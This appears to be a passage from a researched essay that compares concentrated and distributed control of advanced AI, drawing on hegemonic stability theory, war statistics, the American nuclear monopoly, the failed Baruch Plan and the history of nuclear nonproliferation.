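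Supporters of concentration can also argue that making a good regime permanent is not wrong. In the break-even condition, λ is then 1 and lock-in causes no loss. Few people object to making the abolition of slavery irreversible. But it is hard to know in advance which values deserve this protection. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists political and philosophical developments since 1925, including the spread of universal human rights, the end of colonial empires, environmentalism and later waves of feminism. Leaders who had fixed their values in 1925 would have shut out most of these. The list also includes fascism and Maoism, harmful changes that they might have prevented. A dominant actor could reduce the risk of permanent error by fixing only a few rules, such as free elections and a ban on mass killing, and leaving everything else open, but it would still have to be willing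 to obey those rules itself.

### Which losses people could undo

80,000 Hours quotes Toby Ord's test for whether a terrible regime counts as an existential catastrophe. It counts if it destroys almost all of humanity's chances of a good future, even if it lasts less than millions of years or is possible to escape. If those chances are still open when the regime ends, Ord calls it a "dark age".

A society can therefore reverse a misuse of power as long as somebody can still remove the ruler, though the deaths are permanent. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years before a Vietnamese invasion drove them from power. No neighbour could do this to a country that held a monopoly on advanced AI. Total failure is reversible if enough people survive with the knowledge to rebuild without outside help. Lock-in is by definition irreversible in practice, and extinction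 is also irreversible.

This distinction greatly affects the break-even calculation. If every bad regime in the original example fell before the century ended and did no lasting damage, the chance of a good outcome under concentration would be 81% instead of 65%. Concentration would then beat distributed control if distributed control's yearly hazard were above about 0.2%, instead of 0.43%. Over a longer future, the bad years would matter even less. With no time limit and a residual hazard of 0.1%, fifty worthless years at the start would remove only about 5% of the expected value.

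A monopoly can become irreversible before its holder has done anything wrong. As long as the army, the police and the data centres need human staff, and other countries can still make advanced chips, people have ways to resist or start again. Once AI does those jobs and the other chip factories have closed, people depend on the holder's goodwill. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries. They also argue that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before an intelligence explosion begins.

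## Statistical studies of dominant states and war

Political scientists have tested whether the world was safer when one state was much stronger than any rival. The best-known theory, hegemonic stability theory, holds that the international order is most stable when one state, the hegemon, predominates. It began in the 1970s as a theory of trade and finance and did not address catastrophe. Related theories make a similar claim about war.

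### One dominant state and the world economy

Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, trace the theory to Charles Kindleberger, Robert Gilpin and Krasner himself. All three thought that Britain stabilised the world economy in the late nineteenth century and the United States did so after 1945. Between the world wars Britain was too weak for the role and the United States did not want it, and countries closed their markets to one another.

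Kindleberger treated a stable world economy as a collective good, which benefits every country whether or not it helps to pay. A small country prefers to let others pay because its own contribution makes little difference. In a world with only small and medium-sized countries, too few would contribute. Only a hegemon gains enough from stability to bear the cost alone, which it does by keeping its market open in recessions, lending in crises and supplying a currency that others can use.

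Gilpin and Krasner accepted this argument but put more weight on security. Trade may enrich two countries but strengthen one more than the other, so a government that fears its neighbour may refuse it. A hegemon is strong enough not to worry about this, and it can use rewards or pressure to get other states to open their markets.

Both versions implied that markets would close as American power declined, and in the mid-1970s all three scholars expected this. Webb and Krasner checked the prediction with six measures of American power: the size of the economy, income per person, growth, and shares of world trade, foreign investment and monetary reserves. Most fell sharply until about 1970 and then levelled off.

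| American share of | Around 1950 | 1970 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| World trade | 33% | 26% | 28% |
| World monetary reserves | 50% | 16% | 14% |

Markets stayed open anyway. World trade grew 1.45 times as fast as output in the 1960s, and still 1.38 times as fast between 1980 and 1987. International bank lending rose from $12 billion in 1964 to nearly $1.5 trillion in 1985, and tariffs fell to historic lows. But as the theory predicted, exchange rates and oil prices became less stable, and the share of American manufactured imports subject to quotas and similar barriers rose from 6% to 13% between 1980 and 1983. Webb and Krasner still conclude that if the United States had stopped being a hegemon, the world economy's strong performance contradicts the theory that stability requires one.

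Defenders of the theory could reply that the United States was still a hegemon, or that markets close only long after a hegemon declines. But nobody had worked out how long that delay should be, and without a time limit almost any evidence could be made to fit the theory. Webb and Krasner prefer a Cold War explanation. Because the United States shared an enemy with its allies, it could let Japan and West Germany grow faster than itself without feeling less secure. On this account, open markets depended on a rival as well as a leader, so a dominant actor with no rival would have one less reason to be generous.

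### Cooperation without a hegemon

In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane accepted that American dominance partly explained the cooperation of the 1950s and 1960s, but denied that cooperation had to end when that dominance did. International institutions are hard to build but useful once built, because they give governments information about one another and make cheating easier to notice. States may therefore maintain institutions they could not have created without a hegemon.

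Duncan Snidal made a different objection in 1985, that a few states together can supply a collective good. Suppose that stabilising the world economy costs 10 and is worth 30 in total, and that each state benefits in proportion to its size. A state with half the world economy gains 15, so it will pay the whole cost itself. Three states with 15% each gain only 4.5, so none would pay alone, but together they gain 13.5 and can profitably share the cost. If one refused to contribute, the other two would not pay, because they gain only 9 between them. David Lake likewise argued that two dominant states could cooperate.

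The same reasoning could apply to a few governments that jointly paid for AI safety research or monitoring for new pathogens. It is less reassuring about weapons, because a country that refuses to disarm could cancel everyone's gains rather than just reduce them, as a refusal to trade does.

### Equal power and the risk of war

*The Theory of Hegemonic War* (Gilpin, 1988) bases its account of great wars on Thucydides' history of the war between Athens and Sparta. In this account, the international system is stable while everyone knows which state is strongest. When a challenger grows faster than the leader, other states gather into two camps, and a minor crisis can start a war over who will lead. Sparta's leaders came to believe that time favoured Athens, so they were deciding only when to fight. The same motive for preventive attack could arise in a race for AGI.

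Gilpin concedes that his theory can explain such wars afterwards but cannot predict when one will happen, who will start it or what will follow. A. F. K. Organski's power-transition theory is easier to test. According to the theory, a major war is most likely when a dissatisfied challenger draws level with the dominant state. The theory also assumes that the dominant state rewards its allies and holds back its rivals instead of providing benefits for everyone.

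Kim (1992), in *Power Transitions and Great Power War from Westphalia to Waterloo*, tested the theory on the great powers from 1648 to 1815. Kim measured each power's strength by its army, population and navy, then added the support it could expect from allies. In the most unequal case, the weaker side had about 15% of the stronger side's strength. With other factors held constant, the estimated probability of war is 62% at that ratio and 96% at full equality. These probabilities are for pairs of opposing powers over periods of years, so they are not yearly hazards. The pairs are also not fully independent. Ten come from 1800 to 1815, when one government's decision to fight often affected another's, so Kim treats the significance tests as only a rough guide.

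*Do Hegemons Distribute Private Goods?* (Bussmann and Oneal, 2007), a much larger study, examines separately whether a dominant state avoids wars of its own and whether it keeps other states at peace. It uses about 915,000 yearly observations of pairs of states between 1885 and 2001 to look for disputes in which one state used or threatened force against another and at least one soldier died. It treats Britain as the dominant state until 1945 and the United States afterwards.

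States with unequal power fought each other less. Attacks were most likely when the two states were roughly equal, with the attacker slightly weaker. The coefficients imply that the odds of an attack were about 20% lower when the balance of power was ten times more lopsided than at that point, and about 60% lower when it was a hundred times more lopsided. However, unsettled borders may cause some of the wars that seem to result from equal power, because neighbouring countries often gain independence at about the same time and have similar strength.

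This protection did not extend to states aligned with the hegemon. States with alliances similar to the hegemon's seemed safer from attack until Bussmann and Oneal accounted for shared borders, and the effect disappeared in their full model. The hegemon's close allies were more likely to win wars when attacked, though apparently not because they received more military help. Bussmann and Oneal conclude that hegemonic stability theory and power-transition theory both exaggerate the leading state's influence.

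A state that dominates each of its rivals may still not prevent wars between them. Nine states have nuclear weapons, which makes 36 possible pairs, and only eight include the United States. Even if overwhelming American strength prevented war in all eight, peace in the other 28 would depend on deterrence, diplomacy or active American policing.

### How concentrated power has to be

*The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War* (Mansfield, 1992) found an upside-down U relationship between the concentration of power and war, with the most wars at middling levels of concentration and fewer at either end. The number of major powers and the inequality among them both affected how often wars occurred, and the effect of each depended on the other.

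If this pattern held for AI, a world moving from several equal powers to one dominant actor would have to pass through a dangerous intermediate stage, much as in the race model of *Safety Not Guaranteed*. An attempt at monopoly that stopped partway might then be worse than either completing it or never starting.

Power can also be highly concentrated in two states rather than one. A standard index of concentration runs from 0, when all the major powers are equally strong, to 1, when one has all the strength. If one of five major powers has 60% of their combined strength and the others have 10% each, the index is 0.50. If two have 45% each and the other three split the remaining 10% evenly, it is 0.51. Peace at high concentration could therefore be evidence that two superpowers keep the peace as much as evidence that one does.

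The choice of measure also matters. In *The Structure of Global Economic Integration and Conflict*, a master's thesis covering 1860 to 2000, Patterson (2009) measured the concentration of the world economy and found less conflict when it was high. Patterson also found less conflict when the leading economy had higher tariffs, which fits poorly with the view that a hegemon keeps the peace by promoting open trade.

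### The argument over the unipolar era

After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States had no rival of comparable strength. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that this would favour peace, because no other state could hope to defeat the United States in a contest for world leadership and American protection would give other major powers less reason to compete with one another.

Monteiro replied in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that the United States had been at war for 13 of the 22 years since the end of the Cold War. Those two decades made up less than a tenth of American history but accounted for more than a quarter of the country's years at war. Monteiro agrees that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one, but argues that other wars are still possible. The dominant state comes into conflict with weaker states if it tries to preserve or improve its position, and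 those states may fight each other if it withdraws.

The disagreement is partly about what to count. Reviewing Monteiro's article in *Article Review 17*, Wohlforth (2012) points out that Monteiro used the share of years in which great powers were at war. With only one great power, this measure reflects only what the United States did. Had there been four other great powers, all at peace, the same American wars would have given an average of 12% instead of 59%. Wohlforth prefers measures that cover everyone, such as the number of wars, the number of deaths and the chance that a person will die in organised violence. By all of these, he maintains, the years after 1990 were the most peaceful since the modern system of states took shape in the seventeenth century.

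Wohlforth's measures are better for estimating the danger to humanity. But he grants that strength alone does not explain peace among the other major powers, because the United States had to choose to provide security abroad. He thought unipolarity made American wars possible but not inevitable, so leaders might learn from Iraq and intervene less. Monteiro expected the fighting to continue as long as the United States remained dominant.

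The most recent test supports Monteiro on how the dominant state behaves. *Unipolarity and the increasing frequency of US military intervention* (Hägerdal, Kushi and Toft, 2025) compared American interventions between 1945 and 1990 with those after 1990. The data run to 2019 and include threats and displays of force as well as wars. After controlling for earlier interventions and other likely causes, the study found that interventions became significantly more frequent once the United States had no equal.

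Responsible Statecraft (2022) published totals from the same dataset that give a rough idea of the size of the change. It lists 392 interventions since 1776, half of them between 1950 and 2019 and more than a quarter since the end of the Cold War. That means at most about 2.4 a year from 1950 to 1990 and at least 3.4 a year from 1991 to 2019, a rise of 40% or more. The loss of a rival may not explain all of the rise, since the later period also includes the attacks of September 2001. Hägerdal and colleagues also caution that unipolarity may draw the hegemon into more disputes without making the whole system more violent.

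Even if the unipolar era was unusually peaceful, American dominance may not have been the reason. The political scientist Christopher Fettweis argued in 2017 that the evidence for a causal link was thin and that the peace would probably outlast American dominance. A Cato Institute paper on the idea of a "Pax Americana" attributes the peace to a growing aversion to war, and notes that Europe, once the most warlike continent, had gone 75 years without a substantial war between states.

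Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 ended that run, but supporters of the hegemonic explanation can say that American dominance was already fading. Peter Toft (2025), in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, describes a world moving towards two leading powers, the United States and China. But Russia had nuclear weapons throughout the unipolar era, so the United States might have been no more willing to fight it in 2002 than in 2022.

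### Few hegemons and few great wars

Statistical studies of hegemony may include a million observations but only two hegemons. Scholars also disagree about when those hegemons were dominant. Mansfield (1988) compared three sets of dates in *The Distribution of Wars over Time*, using 1980 as the end of the last period where a scholar had given no clear end.

| Scholar | Periods of hegemony or leadership |
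|---|---|
| Gilpin | Britain 1815–1914, United States 1945–1980 |
| Wallerstein | Netherlands 1625–1672, Britain 1815–1873, United States 1945–1967 |
| Modelski | Portugal 1494–1580, Netherlands 1609–1688, Britain 1713–1802 and 1815–1937, United States 1945–1980 |

The First World War began under British leadership by Modelski's dates, in the final year of British hegemony by Gilpin's, and long after it had ended by Wallerstein's. With Modelski's dates, wars between states were more common when there was no leader, but the other two sets of dates gave very different results. Mansfield also found that the leading lists of wars agreed poorly on how many began each year, although many tests gave similar answers whichever list he used.

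Dominance is also hard to separate from other causes of peace. American hegemony and nuclear weapons both date from 1945, and Gilpin attributes the order that followed to mutual deterrence between the superpowers. Democracy may also explain the peace, since the main allies of both Britain and the United States were democracies. In Bussmann and Oneal's full model, the odds that one democracy would start a deadly dispute with another were about 64% lower than for most other pairs, roughly the same effect as a hundredfold difference in power.

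The wars that matter most for cumulative risk are too rare for these methods. Gilpin counts three hegemonic wars in modern times: the Thirty Years' War, the wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon, and the First World War, with the Second as its continuation. That is about one every 109 years between 1619 and 1945. Even if such wars still began at the same average rate, there would be a 48% chance of seeing none in the 81 years since 1945, and a 73% chance of none in the 35 years since the Soviet collapse. The chance of seeing none would fall to 5% only after about 325 years. The illustrative comparisons between distributed control and monopoly depend on differences of a few tenths of a percentage point a year, which are too small to detect from this history.

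### From hegemons to a monopoly on AI

The finding most likely to apply to AI is that very unequal opponents seldom fight. A state facing an adversary with far better AI would have little hope of winning, so a wide lead should make war between the two less likely while it lasted. The United States intervened more often after 1990, which is a reason to allow for more frequent use of force when estimating the residual hazard under a monopoly, although few interventions carry any risk of global catastrophe.

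A hegemon can also persuade other states to accept limits on their weapons. According to *A subtle call to greatness*, unipolarity helped the United States get the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended indefinitely in 1995, even though many governments considered the treaty unjust.

Economic hegemony is a poor model for an AI monopoly. The United States supported an open system in which its allies caught up, whereas a monopolist has to prevent others from catching up. American limits on trade with the Soviet bloc are a closer precedent. Webb and Krasner report that American exporters lost business because of these limits, which also caused considerable tension with allies, whose own rules were looser. Despite the limits, the Soviet Union reached nuclear parity with the United States.

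These studies also cover only war and economic disorder. They do not estimate how a dominant actor would affect the risk of accidents, engineered pandemics or AI that escapes human control.

The biggest difference is that no historical hegemon could disarm everyone else. Between 1816 and 2007, the strongest state never had much more than 60% of the major powers' combined strength, as measured by an index of military spending, army size, industry and population. In half of those years, it had about 37% or less. Monteiro lists eight other states whose nuclear weapons could deter even the United States at the height of its dominance. He restricts his theory to such worlds and says it would no longer apply if one state could control how all the others behaved abroad.

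An actor with a large enough lead in AI might be able to disable its rivals' missiles or prevent them from building new ones. That could make both war between states and resistance to the dominant actor almost impossible. The statistics contain no such case. Monteiro does not count even the United States of 1945 to 1949, when no other country had an atomic bomb, because the Soviet army was stronger on the ground in Europe and Asia.

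## The American nuclear monopoly and the failed plan for international control

From August 1945 to August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. This is the closest precedent for one state having a monopoly on advanced AI. If a world with several nuclear powers faces a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, four years of complete safety lower the cumulative risk by only about 4 percentage points. To reduce the risk much further, the United States would have had to use its monopoly to stop other countries from ever building bombs. Americans proposed doing this both by agreement and by force.

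### A weapon in short supply

The United States had very few bombs during its nuclear monopoly. The Department of Energy (1993) released official totals after decades of secrecy. The environmental group NRDC gives higher figures in its *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*.

| Year | Department of Energy | NRDC |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
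| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), military planners thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, but in 1947 the armed forces had no teams to assemble the few bombs they had. By both counts of the stockpile, it did not pass 400 until 1951, two years after the monopoly ended.

Even a large atomic attack might not have won a war against the Soviet Union. In May 1949 a committee led by an Air Force general made the first systematic estimate of what an atomic offensive would achieve, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, 1949). The committee expected up to 2.7 million deaths in 70 Soviet cities, but did not think the bombing alone would make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its leaders' control.

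Hardly anyone in Washington knew how weak the monopoly was. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies this period for lessons about AI, describes a war plan from January 1946 that assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven. President Truman was visibly shocked when he learned the true number in 1947. Two years later Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the bomb under civilian control, complained that only a few officials and senior officers knew whether the country had five bombs or five hundred. In a speech partly reproduced in FAS's *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), he said this question was fundamental to democratic government. Secrecy about a dominant actor's strength can thus keep its own legislature, as well as its rivals, from judging its capabilities.

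American leaders valued the bomb mainly as a counterweight to the Soviet army, which still had about 175 divisions after demobilising. Nobody can tell whether the bomb prevented an invasion of Western Europe, because American officers generally believed in the late 1940s that Moscow wanted to avoid a war anyway. The bomb was less useful for getting concessions. Secretary of State James Byrnes turned to international control in late 1945 after finding that the monopoly did not help him in negotiations. The monopoly also did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

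### One authority for all dangerous work

In September 1944, almost a year before Hiroshima, the government's senior science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned that other countries could catch up within four years. They recommended sharing scientific information and setting up international inspections. By early 1946, a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had decided that inspections would not be enough. Their plan became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

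The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every activity that could lead to a bomb, while states kept their power stations and civilian research. No state would dominate this monopoly. Spreading its plants among several countries would have limited the damage if the authority collapsed, because no country would be left with all of them, but each host country would have had plants to seize.

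The consultants relied on the hope that adding other isotopes to reactor fuel would "denature" it, making it very hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists criticised the idea as soon as the plan became public, and later experience has not supported it. The report also gave no rules for punishing violators. According to OSTI's *International Control*, an official American history, the drafters left them out because they did not want to suggest that they mistrusted the Soviet Union.

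Truman put Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, in charge of the negotiations. In June 1946 Baruch told the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). He insisted on penalties for countries that broke the rules of his plan, the Baruch Plan, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape them. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan.

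| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activities | The authority owns and runs them, including mines | The authority owns or manages them, but private firms mine and refine | States keep them and promise not to make weapons |
| Punishment | Not specified | Swift and certain, with no veto | Left to each country's own laws, and the veto remains |
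| American bombs | Given up last | Given up last | Destroyed within three months |

In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council.

### Why the Soviet Union refused

The order of the steps was a serious obstacle. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, while the United States kept its bombs and could go on making more. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium supplies and its scientific progress, both unknown to the Americans. The plan required it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Gromyko's proposal would have required the United States to disarm first,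 without any reliable way to check that others were not building bombs.

Inspectors would have needed wide access to Soviet territory to reassure Washington, but that access would also have revealed targets for American bombers. Soviet officials also expected the United States and its allies to dominate any international authority. Baruch put most of his effort into abolishing the veto, which Wallace and other critics considered irrelevant. They argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war over it with or without a veto.

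Stalin probably did not want an agreement on any terms Washington would accept. He had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables showing that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection within the Security Council system. The article cautions that this does not show he thought a deal possible or desirable, because he also wanted to deny the Americans any political benefit from their monopoly. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not either.

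Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that removing any one cause would not have prevented it. They think better-informed and better-organised negotiators would probably have failed too, and that success would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military strength on both sides or much greater fear of an arms race. They also cite a historian's suggestion that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in late 1945.

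Historians also disagree about American motives. Some think Baruch designed his plan as propaganda, knowing that Moscow would reject it. Others point to his vanity, his wish to protect private industry and his fear that the Soviet Union would cheat. There is less evidence about Soviet thinking. Zaidi and Dafoe also acknowledge that a single large shock could have changed the outcome. The episode therefore shows how hard it is for a monopolist to give up its advantage safely, but not that every such attempt must fail.

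### The case for preventive war

Some Americans, including the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, argued for using force while the Soviet Union had no bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which the United States would drop atomic bombs on Soviet nuclear facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had opposed the First World War, supported using coercion to control atomic weapons. In *The Atomic Bomb*, an article he was writing when the bomb fell on Nagasaki, Russell (1945) preferred an international authority with sole control of these weapons, but he expected both great powers to refuse. His second choice was for the United States to use its "temporary superiority" to impose disarmament on every country outside a close alliance with it. If this took one or two wars, he expected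 them to be short. Hayhurst (1991) counts at least twelve occasions between 1945 and 1949 on which Russell proposed pressing the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan.

Whether this amounted to advocating preventive war is still disputed. Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that it did not, because Russell wanted to threaten war to get an agreement. At Westminster School in 1948, Russell said that if Soviet policy stayed aggressive, war before the Soviet Union had the bomb would be better than war afterwards, and that either was better than surrender. He still preferred that Moscow back down. But in a private letter that year he wrote that he did not think the Russians would yield without war, and that war would be worthwhile even if it ruined Western Europe for centuries. When a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated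 preventive war, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it", then explained that he had meant pressure backed by a willingness to fight.

The distinction matters more for judging Russell's intentions than for estimating the risk. He accepted that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out. If the other side will probably refuse, a sincere threat is almost as likely to lead to war as a plan to attack. That danger belongs in the transition risk in the break-even calculation, and it would have been large. Zaidi and Dafoe roughly estimate that a general war would have killed millions of Soviet citizens and hundreds of thousands or even millions of people in allied countries. Soviet troops would probably have occupied much of Europe for at least a year.

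The United States did not attack, partly because it could not be sure of winning. It had few bombs and a much-reduced army, and planners did not know where many of the targets were. The public was tired of war, and many officials thought that they had plenty of time and that alliances and economic aid could contain the Soviet Union. Open discussion of preventive war grew only after the monopoly ended in 1949. In April 1950 a major policy paper, NSC-68, rejected the idea, partly because a surprise attack would disgust many Americans and allies and make it hard to build a stable peace.

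The United States did not try to conquer the world while it was the only state with nuclear weapons. Supporters of concentrated control can cite this, but it is weak evidence of restraint because the United States might have failed if it had tried. A single case is also not enough to estimate how often monopolists would abuse their power. If half of all possible holders would attack, there would still be an even chance that the first one would not.

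### How the monopoly ended

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. American war planners had assumed that their monopoly would most probably last until 1956. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime Manhattan Project that built the bomb, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to a car. He and others also thought that the Soviet Union lacked enough high-grade uranium and the technology to use poorer ore quickly. Some officials were so confident that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests. Bush and Conant's estimate of four years, made before the first bomb existed, was much closer.

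Spies helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb. The physicist Klaus Fuchs, who came to the Manhattan Project with the British team, passed information from it to Moscow, which was particularly useful because Stalin had decided to copy the American method. The United States also gave some information away by publishing the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb, in August 1945. The Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian. Groves had supported publication to justify the project's high cost and to set a clear limit on what people could reveal, and he wrongly assumed that the report would be of little use to the Soviet Union. He later removed a passage about an unexpected problem with the plutonium reactors, but Soviet readers compared the two editions and noticed what was missing.

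Information alone could not produce a bomb. Scientists tried to persuade the American public that there was no single "atomic secret", because the basic physics was already known and a rival mainly needed skilled people, factories and money. In 1946 Soviet engineers were still struggling to build an experimental reactor and separate uranium on a large scale. One historian estimates that the Soviet programme cost more than the American one. Perfect secrecy might have delayed the Soviet bomb but would not have prevented a determined state from building one.

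American ignorance about the Soviet programme reduced the pressure to reach an agreement while the United States still had the advantage, but it may also have prevented a war. Zaidi and Dafoe think that credible news of Soviet progress could have turned scattered talk of a preventive strike into a serious option. Better intelligence about a rival's AI could likewise make either a deal or an attack more likely.

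### How an AI monopoly would differ

The American monopoly was weak partly because each bomb took scarce material and skilled labour to make. A developer that has trained an AI system can run as many copies as its chips allow, so it might use its lead almost at once. More nuclear weapons also add little strategic value once a country can retaliate after any attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which the value of better AI would level off. For both reasons, an AI monopoly could give its holder far more power than the United States had in 1945.

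A monopoly on advanced AI could be harder to keep than the American nuclear monopoly was. Governments controlled early nuclear research and carried it out at a few sites, whereas private companies lead AI development and much of the science is public. Theft could also be more damaging. After stealing bomb designs, the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, but a thief who copies a model's weights needs only suitable hardware to run the model.

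International control of AI would face some of the same difficulties as nuclear control did in 1946. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan depended on separating safe nuclear work from dangerous work, which would be hard to do with AI because the same chips and models can serve medicine or war. Inspectors would also find AI harder to monitor than mines, reactors and test explosions. Negotiators in 1946 knew what the bomb had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but governments may have to decide about AI before any comparable disaster.

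*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers have also drawn the lesson that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a single powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than limited enforcement aimed at particular dangers. The International Atomic Energy Agency is an example of the limited approach. It was founded in 1957, when three countries already had nuclear weapons, and its powers were far weaker than Baruch had wanted.

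## The spread of nuclear weapons and the record of near accidents

By 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. In March that year President Kennedy told reporters that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Gard (2012) recounts in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* that Kennedy then said there might be as many as 25 at some point in the 1970s.

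Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The United States, Russia, Britain and France were the first four, and China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have since joined them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil.

Kennedy may have been wrong because governments stopped the spread, or because fewer countries wanted the bomb than he feared. He was also arguing for a nuclear test ban at the time, which gave him a reason to stress the danger. The history is still relevant to two parts of the break-even calculation: whether the world can keep dangerous technology in few hands without a monopoly, and how much each new holder adds to the yearly hazard.

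### What kept the number down

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they get help with civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to pursue disarmament. The treaty has 191 parties by the United Nations' count. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

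The number of members is weak evidence that the Non-Proliferation Treaty works, because a country that never wanted a bomb gives up nothing by signing. The treaty can still help countries that would build a bomb only if a neighbour did. Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats proliferation as many separate prisoner's dilemmas between local rivals, and shows how the superpowers could resolve them by combining threats and bribes.

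Security guarantees were one of the larger inducements for countries to forgo nuclear weapons. An ally that trusts the American arsenal to protect it has less need for its own, and the United States can threaten to withdraw that protection. It made this threat to South Korea in the mid-1970s, and South Korea then dropped its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium.

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, finds that since the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat of sanctions credible, sanctions have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes but have not stopped programmes already under way. He explains that the governments that fear sanctions most never start a programme, so sanctions fall mainly on governments that have already decided to endure them, such as North Korea and Pakistan, which both built bombs. Julia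 MacDonald, discussing Miller's later book in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, calls his case for the role of American sanctions convincing.

Deterrence of this kind requires a state that others dare not offend, and a promise to leave them alone if they comply. Without that promise, a government expects punishment either way and has little reason to do so. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) warned that the United States had undermined the promise by punishing Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya even after they took steps to limit their programmes.

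The historian Francis Gavin argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015) that the United States worked to keep nuclear weapons from allies as well as enemies, and that this aim was separate from containing the Soviet Union. Bell et al. (2023) report a growing consensus that nonproliferation was a core part of American strategy after 1945. The nonproliferation tools they list include alliances, sanctions, civilian nuclear exports, the promotion of norms against nuclear weapons, and sabotage.

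The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman 2015) compares them to a cartel. It argues that widespread restraint was possible only because the two superpowers colluded to coerce some states, and that this coercion was feasible only because most other states complied voluntarily under the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The paper draws on the history of the treaty negotiations and on data about how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. It concludes, contrary to earlier studies, that the treaty system substantially reduced proliferation.

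The Soviet Union feared that a proposed NATO nuclear fleet would give West Germany access to the bomb. Between 1964 and 1966, it reached an agreement with the United States on NATO nuclear sharing, which CNA's *Working with the Adversary* includes among its cases of great-power cooperation. The United States gave up the fleet but kept the right to station its own weapons in allied countries, which made it possible to agree on the NPT.

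Security guarantees and sanctions depended mostly on American strength, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty depended on agreement between two hostile superpowers during the Cold War. Neither was dominant, and neither could have pressured the other's allies as it could its own. The treaty is some evidence that a few rivals can stop a technology from spreading further without one defeating the rest, as long as each would lose from its spread. It is weaker evidence about competing AI companies, because they can profit by selling the technology to anyone.

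### Attacking a programme

A state can also bomb a rival's nuclear plants. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked a nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so. Attacks were more likely if the two countries had recently fought, if their foreign policies diverged, and if the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic. States that felt threatened enough were willing to attack despite serious consequences.

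In 1981 Israel destroyed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor under international inspection. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) concludes that the attack turned a hesitant Iraqi nuclear weapons effort into a determined and secret one. Iraq still had no bomb when it lost the Gulf War ten years later, so the attack may have delayed Iraq's progress while increasing the eventual danger.

In a more recent case, the United States and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants known to be operating. IAEA inspectors had planned to visit a fourth, newly declared plant at Isfahan on 13 June, the day the bombing began. In November 2026, the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*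 (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) adds that Iran has not accounted for its highly enriched uranium, some of which is close to weapons grade.

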